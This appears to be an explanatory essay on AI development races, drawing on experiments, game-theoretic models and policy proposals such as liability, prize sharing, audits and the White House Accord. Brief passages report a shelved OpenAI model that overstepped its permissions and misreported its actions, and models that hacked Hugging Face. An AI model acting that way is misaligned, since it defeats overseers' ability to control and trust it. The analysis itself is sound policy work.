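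Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more straight away. If one player chose Unsafe and the other chose Safe, the first got 2.4 tokens and the second got 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, they got 2 tokens each, and if both chose Safe, they got 1 each. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won a prize of 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

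A winner could still lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. A winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% risk. Losers faced no such risk and kept their small earnings even if the winner had a setback.

Of 471 recruits, 338 entered the main analysis. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. The table shows what a player would earn on average by choosing Unsafe in every round of a nine-round race (the average length under these rules) and how often people chose it from the second round on. For comparison, a player who always chose Safe would earn 59 tokens against a rival who did the same and about 5 against one who always chose Unsafe.

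| Maximum risk | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 49 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 7 | 56% |

For a player who sticks to one choice, Unsafe is the better bet at 60% if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the rival will always choose Unsafe, but at 90% the player would have to be 97% sure of it. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference, and the sample was large enough to make a fall of ten percentage points or more in Unsafe choices unlikely.

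Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe rounds. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe round out of nine is enough to win the whole prize. When the maximum risk is 90%, that round adds only a 10% chance of a setback, so this strategy is worth about 99 tokens, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout. The rival can reason in the same way, and the two may then push each other into more and more Unsafe rounds. A fair amount of Unsafe play at 90% therefore doesn't show that people ignored the odds. But people in the 60% and 90% groups played alike, even though each Unsafe round added one and a half times as much risk at 90%. A winner who chose Unsafe 56% of the time had about a one-in-three chance of losing everything in the 60% group and a one-in-two chance in the 90% group.

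The second registered question was whether people who like risk choose Unsafe more often. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 tokens to an even chance of 2 or 70. Their picks didn't predict how they played.

### How far the results were from the theory

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of the experiment in which players tend to copy habits that earn high payoffs. It allows four habits: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one after opening with Safe and the other after opening with Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs this model and reports that, at the standard setting, it predicts 99% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Participants played Unsafe less often at 60% than at 10%, where the model predicts almost no change,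 and about as often at 90% as at 60%, where it predicts a steep drop.

The model fits the results best when it assumes that players respond only weakly to payoffs. Under that assumption, a player who compares their habit with one that earns 50 tokens more switches to it 62% of the time, while choosing at random would give 50%.

Even the drop between 10% and 60% is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. When they controlled for nationality and other differences between participants, the drop was no longer statistically significant.

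If people barely react when the risk rises from 60% to 90%, the exact thresholds that some models depend on, such as the 33% and 78% in Han and colleagues' earlier race, are a poor guide to behaviour. However, companies with billions at stake have more reason to calculate than volunteers playing for £2.

### What the players responded to

After finding no support for either registered prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. Results found this way are more likely to be flukes, because researchers who check many possible patterns will usually find some by chance.

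The clearest pattern was that people tended to follow their rival. In the main analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high if the rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 67%. The link was weaker in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play. There the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players happened to favour Unsafe.

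The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out how each player opened the race. The effect was reversed after a round in which only one player chose Unsafe, when that player was slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

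If the copying is real, it supports the models in which a developer's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, and it means one lab's restraint could spread to others. The lack of any link with the gambles suggests that a race can become dangerous even when the people in it aren't reckless.

But every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition caused the Unsafe choices. People playing alone might have chosen Unsafe just as often, since it paid more in every round. The experiment also can't show whether people would take more care, or less, when a disaster hurts everyone. Each setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, while the models of shared harm depend on the damage one developer does to the others.

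### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to AI language models. They first tested one of the models, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, for comprehension of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time and always read the payoff of a single round correctly. But it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs 16.7% of the time. A model can therefore explain the game and choose a legal move without reliably calculating the move's expected payoff.

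Seven other models then played the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, their rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came close to the human figure of 56%, but about half of its games matched none of the common patterns of play. The detailed check covered only the small model, so the others may understand the game much better. Even so, choices varied so much between models that a simulated race is better evidence about the chosen model than about AI companies.

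### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to test whether scientists rush most on the most valuable projects.

They estimated each project's potential by predicting how many citations the structure would attract, using facts a scientist would know at the start, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They measured quality with the archive's own scores. One of these is resolution, the finest detail visible in the experimental data, which researchers can't improve by presenting their results more favourably.

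Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were four percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams, an increase of 60%. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which would be enough to move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

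Hill and Stein checked whether structures of important proteins are lower in quality because those proteins are harder to work on. They looked at structural-genomics groups, which the US government funds to map a wide variety of proteins and which care less about being first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should have fallen just as steeply in these groups as a protein's potential rose, but it fell less steeply. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein varied how much competition scientists from several fields believed they faced. Those who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and ran fewer quality checks.

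Of all the evidence here, Hill and Stein's study comes closest to showing that competition itself makes people cut corners. It resembles Loury's patent race because the teams can't see each other's progress and so can't respond to it. It also matches the two-lab example, in which the gain from skipping testing grows with the prize, though the mechanism is slightly different. In Hill and Stein's account, a valuable project attracts more competitors, and each team hurries for fear of losing to one of them. The two-lab example has only one rival, regardless of the size of the prize.

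The race among biologists is also far from winner-take-all. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result received 21% fewer citations than the winners. The paper's 2023 version reported that the beaten teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. If citations were the whole prize, the first team would get about 56% of the total and the second 44%. In the two-lab example, skipping testing becomes worthwhile when the first to finish gets more than about 52% of the prize, so even this modest advantage could plausibly lead scientists to rush.

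Other teams, however, later recovered most of the lost quality by depositing better versions of the same structures. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, at about $120,000 for each repeated structure. Scientists who published a poor structure didn't lose their careers or their lives, and other people paid for much of the repair. They might have been less willing to cut corners if a mistake could have ruined them, as it could ruin a developer in the models.

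There is much less evidence of this kind about firms. Hill and Stein write that the theoretical literature on innovation races is large but that few studies use data, and they name only three notable ones. The evidence about AI developers is mostly their leaders' statements and a few decisions that became public.

### What people inside the labs say

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, someone asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his rivals joined it. He said he thought he would. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men and conclude that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

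The answers fit a stag hunt, in which a player does best by holding back if its rivals do too. They also fit a prisoner's dilemma, because the players in that game would rather all hold back than all race. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether Google would stay paused if it could resume without anyone noticing. Amodei's doubts about enforcement suggest that he expects some developers to be tempted to break a pause. An executive also risks little by supporting a pause that nobody expects to happen.

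In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their request fits Gan's model, in which labs that would never slow down separately would accept a long delay under a common rule. The signatories know the labs well, but they chose to sign, so they may not be typical of lab employees. Pressure from rivals also gives people a convenient way to explain why they work on a technology they consider dangerous.

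Amodei has since supported slowing AI development but not stopping it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and called for slower progress in AI's capabilities. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. The first reason concerns rivals, but the other two would apply even to a developer without any. If he means all three, Anthropic might no longer stop even if every competitor promised to.

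### Why OpenAI may have shelved a model

In the basic two-lab example, neither lab would have run the tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of whether it reported its actions properly.

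The lone developer's calculation explains this decision fairly well. The faults would have made the product worse for buyers, since people who leave an assistant to work alone need it to stick to the task and tell them what it did. Gangwar reported that OpenAI expected the new model to improve most at working without human help. The faults could also have hurt OpenAI directly. Ray quotes Jain as wanting development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI would bear both kinds of damage, so it had reason to avoid them even if it gave no weight to the public.

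Shelving the model also did little to weaken OpenAI's position in the race. Besides GPT-6 Astra, it had released two other new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only a week earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, at most about seven weeks after the shelved model was due. Under Gan's estimate of how much a head start matters, falling seven weeks behind one equal rival would lower a lab's chance of winning from 50% to about 47%. OpenAI probably lost less than that, because it still had its other new models to sell.

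Fear of another scandal may have played a part in the decision. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face over the summer, and Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the investigation also revealed that OpenAI had for months trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. After that, releasing a model known to deceive its developers would have been especially embarrassing. Good publicity is a less likely motive, because OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it.

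That sequence is also a reason not to assume the case is typical. A lab that had cut a test short or released a model despite a bad result would have had even less reason to tell anyone, so outsiders can't infer from the known cases how often labs hold back.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 is harder to explain as care for a product, because the model did not yet exist. Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, which a thief could copy. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary.

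Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Customers could still use the existing models. Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

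Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay put Anthropic six weeks behind two otherwise equal rivals, its chance of winning the prize in Gan's model would fall from 33.3% to about 30.9%, a loss that a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would not accept voluntarily.

The delay may hurt Anthropic's chances much less than this. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Anthropic was delaying one training run without stopping its other research, and adds that the estimate is probably a little too low. In Gan's model, falling three days behind would barely change Anthropic's chance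 of winning, which would be about 33.2%. Even a lab that cared only about the prize might accept that small loss in exchange for better protection against theft, since a rival that stole the weights could take the lead without doing the work.

The estimate measures how much later dangerous systems would arrive. It leaves out any benefit from training the next model with better security and alignment, which was Anthropic's stated purpose. A short delay could help a lot if the company used it to fix a serious weakness, but very little otherwise.

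The 14-day wait may slow progress more than the training delay if Anthropic keeps it up. Lifland estimates that applying it throughout the period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer hopelessly small and compared it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

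### What else could explain the delay

If the delay hurt Anthropic, two of the earlier models could explain it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm may stop first if the danger is great and it trusts its rival to notice and do the same. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm can gain by committing to a slower pace because its rivals then slow down too. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards rules he wants for every company, which fits the hope that others will follow. But a commitment must be credible to slow rivals down, and Anthropic called the 14-day wait an experiment.

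Anthropic's caution could also have commercial explanations. The company had made its stock market debut on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that it also faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies. A public show of caution might have helped it with critics, customers and new shareholders.

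Nolan also reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. If investors had believed that the winner would take everything and that a six-week delay could decide who won, the shares should have fallen. The rise suggests that investors thought the delay was unlikely to lose Anthropic the race, or that they valued a lower risk of theft or scandal. But many things can move a share price on a single day, especially less than two weeks after a company's debut.

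Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) were more sceptical, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that if the company was using the announcement as cover to race ahead, an employee would probably expose it. The transfer of more than 100 people is better evidence of a real sacrifice than the dates are, because a normal training cycle wouldn't require it.

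### Competing to be safer

Amodei believes that competition can also make labs more careful, through what he calls a "race to the top". If one company publishes a safety technique, others can adopt it. A company known for a responsible practice attracts good staff, and its rivals have to match the practice to compete for them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

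This resembles the models in which firms win customers by being safer than their rivals. In the two-lab example, a lab whose rival tests gains 26 by skipping, so a reputation for testing would have to be worth more than that, about a quarter of the whole prize, to make testing the better choice. If skipping gave only a small head start, a much weaker reputation would be enough.

The evidence for this effect is mainly Amodei's own account, and he has an obvious interest in it. The mechanism works only for practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can easily learn whether a company publishes its safety research, but not whether it cut an internal test from six weeks to two. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real". He also says a leading company has the most influence over the others, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

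That last trade-off involves Tan's "saviour premium", the extra reason to deploy first if you think you are safer than your rivals. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, a reader defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with a rough example. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when Anthropic moves quickly and 60% when anyone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. In Tan's formula, that 20-point difference adds a fifth of the harm from a disaster to the value of deploying first. Employees of a competing lab might give the same figures in favour of their own lab, and both groups could not be right.

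## Measures that change the calculation

In the two-lab example, a lab gains 26 by skipping its test if its rival tests, and 28.4 if its rival skips too. A measure must outweigh those gains to make labs test, and how large it must be depends on which part of the calculation it changes.

| Measure | Size that makes testing the best reply to a rival that tests | Size that makes testing always best |
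|---|---|---|
| Harm that a disaster does to both labs | 406 | 1,775 |
| Penalty for the lab that causes a disaster | 371 | 617 |
| Fine for skipping the test, if inspectors always notice | 26 | 28.4 |
| Payment from the winner to the loser | 50 | 54 |

A fine for skipping tests can be small when a lab that skips them is certain to pay it. A penalty imposed only after a disaster has to be far larger, because an untested system causes a disaster only 10% of the time. If inspectors notice only half of the skipped tests, the fine for skipping has to double.

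### Making the lab at fault pay

A penalty deters better than shared harm because a lab can largely avoid the penalty by testing. Even if the rival skips testing, a lab that tests lowers its chance of having to pay from 5% to 0.4%.

The penalty also works only if the lab can pay it. A disaster destroys the prize, so the lab would have only what it already owned. If it owned 200, a court could order it to pay 617 but could collect only 200, and skipping tests while its rival tested would still leave the lab 12 better off on average than testing. The full penalty makes testing the best choice, whatever the rival does, only for a lab that owns more than six times the prize.

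Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people who can't pay in full for the harm they might do have too little reason to take care, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. They also have too little reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the coverage would be for losses they could otherwise leave to their victims.

A government could therefore make insurance compulsory. To cover a penalty of 617, an insurer that breaks even would charge about 62 for an untested system and 12 for a tested one. The lab pays before release, so the higher premium discourages it from skipping tests even if it owns far less than 617. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the lab tested, because otherwise labs pay the same premium whether or not they test. Insurers can run out of money too, and none could cover a global catastrophe.

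The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose the same faults caused a survivable accident five times as often as a disaster. If a lab's rival tests, damages of about 74 per survivable accident would then deter the lab from skipping tests as effectively as a penalty of 371 per disaster. The lab would still have the prize after a survivable accident, so it could pay. But the proposal does nothing about a fault that causes a catastrophe without first causing a smaller accident.

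### Taking the money before release

The earlier example of Tan's model has a 10% risk and a harm of 1,000 to each developer. Either developer deploys once the prize passes 10, although the two together would do best to wait until it passed 232. Tan adds a liability that falls only on the developer that deploys an unsafe system. Every 100 of liability raises the deployment threshold by about 11, so the liability has to reach 2,000, the combined harm to both developers, before the threshold reaches 232. Tan also wants developers to put up money in advance.

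Under Tan's proposal, a developer would place a deposit in a catastrophe bond or with an independent custodian. It would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. In Tan's formula, however, the developer loses the deposit only when the system fails, which happens 10% of the time. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 200 deters as much as a liability of 2,000 that applies only on failure.

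This makes the idea more practical than Tan suggests. Tan accepts that no company or state could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends the mechanism mainly for severe but survivable disasters. Tan also expects it to reduce the risk of worse disasters, because both kinds come from the same faults. Still, a developer that thinks coming second means losing everything may be willing to lose the deposit.

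Choi and colleagues would first set liability so that a firm's share of the harm matches its share of the benefit, as it should for a lone developer. This gives the two firms together the right incentives, but each may still rush to get ahead of the other. The researchers would therefore then reduce the advantage of going first and make firms' systems less alike.

In the earlier example with perfect tests, a 10% risk and a liability of 1,000, two firms rushed to release because the first mover would keep 80% of the market. Cutting that share below about 56% would stop them. Raising the liability above 1,440 would also stop them, but that may exceed the level set in the first step, and the firms might then hold back systems that society would want. Making the systems less alike would help less, because even fully independent faults would lower the value of releasing first by only a tenth.

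Choi and colleagues doubt that policymakers have good tools for the second step, especially when firms rush only because they expect others to. They suggest that direct regulation based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act, may be necessary.

### Sharing the prize

Suppose the winner in the two-lab example must give the loser 40 of the 100 prize, provided no disaster follows. A lab that skips testing while its rival tests then expects 0.72 × 60 + 0.196 × 40, or about 51. Testing is still worth 46, so the gain from skipping falls from 26 to about 5.

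| Loser's share | Gain from skipping, rival tests | Shared harm that deters skipping, rival tests | Shared harm that makes testing always best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 406 | 1,775 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 243 | 1,120 |
| 40 | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| 50 | −0.2 | 0 | 138 |

Splitting the prize equally removes the contest but leaves some free riding. If the rival skips testing, a lab's own test costs 3 and raises the expected value of its half of the prize by only 0.8. For testing to always be the best choice without any other measure, the loser would have to get 54, which is more than the winner would get.

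Sharing the prize makes liability more practical. If the loser gets 40, the penalty needed to make testing always the best choice falls from 617 to about 162, which many more labs could afford.

The same happens in Tan's model, where giving the second developer 40% of the prize raises the deployment threshold from 10 to 50, and a share of about 48% raises it to 232. With a 40% share, a liability of about 330 has the same effect as a liability of 2,000 without sharing. If the harm to each developer were 10,000, the share needed without liability would be 49.8%. Nobody knows how large the harm would be, so Tan recommends sharing more than the formula requires.

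### Whether labs would sign a windfall clause

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI firms promise to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this promise to the race model in which the developer with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins.

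The pledged money goes to charity rather than to the losers, but it can still reduce the incentive to race if both labs care about the cause, because the losing lab then gets some value from the donation too. Suppose each lab values donated money half as much as money it keeps. A pledge of 40 out of 100 then makes winning worth 80 and losing worth 20, which puts the two-lab example in the second row of the table above.

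The effect can be much larger in Bova and colleagues' model. In the two-team race described earlier, with an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 1.5 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster is 52%. If the teams value donated money at half as much as money they keep, pledging 40% of the prize lowers the risk to 42%. Pledging all of it removes the risk and raises each team's expected payoff from 0.24 to 0.5, where 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping everything. Firms have more reason to sign such a pledge when the race is more dangerous. In this race, the teams would agree to give everything away if they valued donations at more than 24% of money they kept. If the maximum capability were 10, which makes the race much safer, they would have to value donations at more than 45%.

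A firm might worry about being the only one to sign. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only when every competitor has joined, so nobody loses by signing first. The drawback is that a single refusal keeps the clause from taking effect at all.

The bigger problem is whether firms would keep the promise. Bova and colleagues argue that firms would rarely want to withdraw during the race, even after learning who was ahead. But a team with a large lead can already take precautions and still win, so it has little to gain from the clause. In the example, a leader that has pledged everything receives 0.5 under the clause. Without the clause, its payoff would equal its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The leader would therefore prefer no clause if its lead exceeded 0.5, which happens in 44% of races.

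A smaller pledge would suit such a leader better. With a lead of 0.5, it could pledge two-thirds of the prize, make its system completely safe and expect a payoff of 0.67 instead of 0.5. But labs that negotiate only after seeing who is ahead would have no clause during the early part of the race.

The winner is most tempted to break the promise after the race, when it has the money and no longer needs its rivals to be careful. Bova and colleagues note that the winner might even have the power to disrupt legal proceedings. If the labs foresee this, they will race as if the clause didn't exist.

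### Making safety cheaper

In the two-lab example, paying for a lab's test would only lower its gain from skipping from 26 to 23. A government could instead pay a bonus to every lab that tests, but each bonus would have to exceed 28.4, so paying both labs would cost more than half the value of the prize.

A government could also change the price of computing power, which labs use for both safety and performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked when this would make a race safer. In their model, each lab chooses how much computing power to buy and how to divide it. Using more of it for performance improves a lab's chance of winning but can make its system harder to control.

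The answer depends on how quickly safety becomes harder as performance improves. Suppose that safety and performance both grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and a lab with a 10% risk of disaster doubles its spending on each:

- If each 1% of extra performance lowers the odds of a safe outcome by 2%, the risk rises to about 14%.
- If each 1% lowers those odds by only 0.5%, the risk falls to about 8.5%.

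More expensive compute makes identical labs safer above the 1% threshold, because they cut back on performance and need less safety work to control what they build. It makes them more dangerous below that threshold.

Jensen and colleagues then consider a government subsidy for one lab's compute. A small subsidy can raise the risk, since the lab spends some of it on performance while its rivals are still close enough to compete. A large enough subsidy leaves the rivals with almost no chance of winning, so the favoured lab can put its cheap compute into safety. The risk of disaster can then fall almost to zero, provided the lab wants performance only to win. A lab that also valued reaching advanced AI sooner might keep spending on speed.

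In the model, subsidizing the most careful lab is reliably best only if that lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do and only the winner can cause a disaster. If a lab is careful because it has more to lose from a disaster, it is often better to subsidize its less careful rival. The rival responds more strongly to competition, so it becomes safer when it gets ahead, while the careful lab gives up less safety to catch up than the rival would. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical cases and did not prove them in general.

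None of these subsidies requires the lab to spend anything on safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest future work on discounts for labs that commit to a level of safety. A lab with such a discount could no longer spend the whole subsidy on speed, but the arrangement would need a way to check the commitment.

Better safety research has a similar weakness. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan's three racing labs begin with a 75% risk of disaster. If they learned 25% more from each month of safety research, the risk would fall to 63% at their original speed. But further delay would then remove less danger, so the labs would speed up and the risk would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the benefit. Because most of the benefit remains, safety research is worth funding even if nobody can slow the race.

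A government could also enter the race with a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives some support to this idea. Such a project could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private labs to be more careful.

### One lab's restraint and a common rule

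If one lab in the basic two-lab example commits to testing, its rival still does best by skipping it. The careful lab gets 16.6, the rival gets 72, and the total risk falls from 10% to 8.4%. A common rule that makes both labs test lowers the risk to 2% and leaves each lab with 46. A lab that tests alone therefore achieves only a fifth of the rule's reduction in risk, at a large loss to itself.

Once the shared harm passes 406, one lab's promise achieves as much as the rule, because a rival that believes it will test too.

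Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that a credible commitment will slow rivals down, but Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. When one lab slows slightly, each rival becomes more likely to win. A rival then has more to lose in a disaster, which is a reason to slow down. But if several labs are competing, its odds also move closer to even, so an extra month's lead raises its chance of winning by more, which is a reason to speed up. With two labs, the reason to slow down is always stronger. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each lab would keep after losing. With four, it has to be worth more than eight times as much.

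Gan's main example has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times each lab's business, so a small act of restraint by one lab doesn't change what the others do. Larger acts do make them slow down:

| Share of compute that one lab puts into capability research | Rivals' share | Risk if only one lab is bound | Risk if all three are bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
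| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a lab that almost stops capability research achieves only about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. This is still 18 percentage points, a large public benefit from one lab's decision. Most of the loss would fall on the lab, though, since it would give up nearly all hope of the prize.

A joint promise to slow down wouldn't be enough either. At the pace that is best for the three labs together, the benefit of another month of delay is far smaller than a lab would need to justify waiting if it were free to race, so each lab would gain by breaking the promise. A common rule needs enforcement, including a way to detect secret progress.

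Companies have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms may support common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A company's request for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it would slow down on its own.

Competition law could hinder an agreement among rivals to slow down, because the agreement may look like a cartel. Gan notes that US guidance on joint research and technical standards allows regulators to assess such agreements case by case. Gan's model supports treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't show that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

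### Publishing research findings

Labs could also slow the race by giving up secrecy. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes each finding about capabilities immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so each has the same chance of winning the prize.

Publication also makes a lab act as if it counted all the danger it adds. Suppose one of three labs does extra research. In the ordinary race, it gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner but counts only a third of the added danger. When findings are public, the labs' shared pace depends on the average of their efforts, so the extra research speeds up each lab by only a third as much. The lab now gets a third of the benefit and counts a third of the danger, so it makes the same comparison as it would under a common rule. In Gan's main example, publication therefore lowers the risk as much as the rule does.

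Sharing research removes the incentive to race only if labs publish everything immediately. A lab that published everything six months late, with two otherwise equal rivals, would keep a six-month lead and raise its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 44%. Keeping some research out of the shared pool would restore the incentive to race in the same way.

Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also see published findings. It also leaves out attacks by people using published methods, because it covers only the danger of losing control of AI. Both omissions make open publication look safer than it would be. The argument for publication applies only to findings about capabilities, since labs that publish only their safety research could still race on everything else.

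*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a more limited kind of sharing. A broker would arrange for labs to use each other's computing power and data, and charge a fee equal to the extra risk of catastrophe from their faster progress. A lab that tried to avoid the fee would lose access to future deals. In the paper's model, labs eventually stop deploying at an expected loss, but only if the broker starts before progress becomes too fast. The broker would also have to price the risk, which nobody can yet measure well.

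### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor
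- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text says that later laws might make the steps compulsory. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

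Gan predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from moving faster. Audits could lead labs to do more safety work, but raising every lab's safety share to 25% of compute, as in the earlier calculation, lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to about 4%. Making the four layers legally binding would still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

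A fall of 21 percentage points would be well worth having, even if a limit on speed could achieve much more. Audits could also support several of the other measures. To set a fair premium, an insurer needs to know whether a lab has tested, and Tan's deposits depend on independent certificates. A trustworthy audit could reassure a lab that will test only if it expects its rival to test. But the lab would need to see the result, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits.

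Gan's prediction also depends on treating speed and safety work as separate choices. In the two-lab example, a lab gets its head start by skipping the test. An auditor who could stop an untested release would remove that head start without limiting the speed of research. Both labs would then test, although they might still look for other ways to save time.

The accord doesn't give auditors that power. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, face no penalty for a bad result, and can release a system before the audit is finished.
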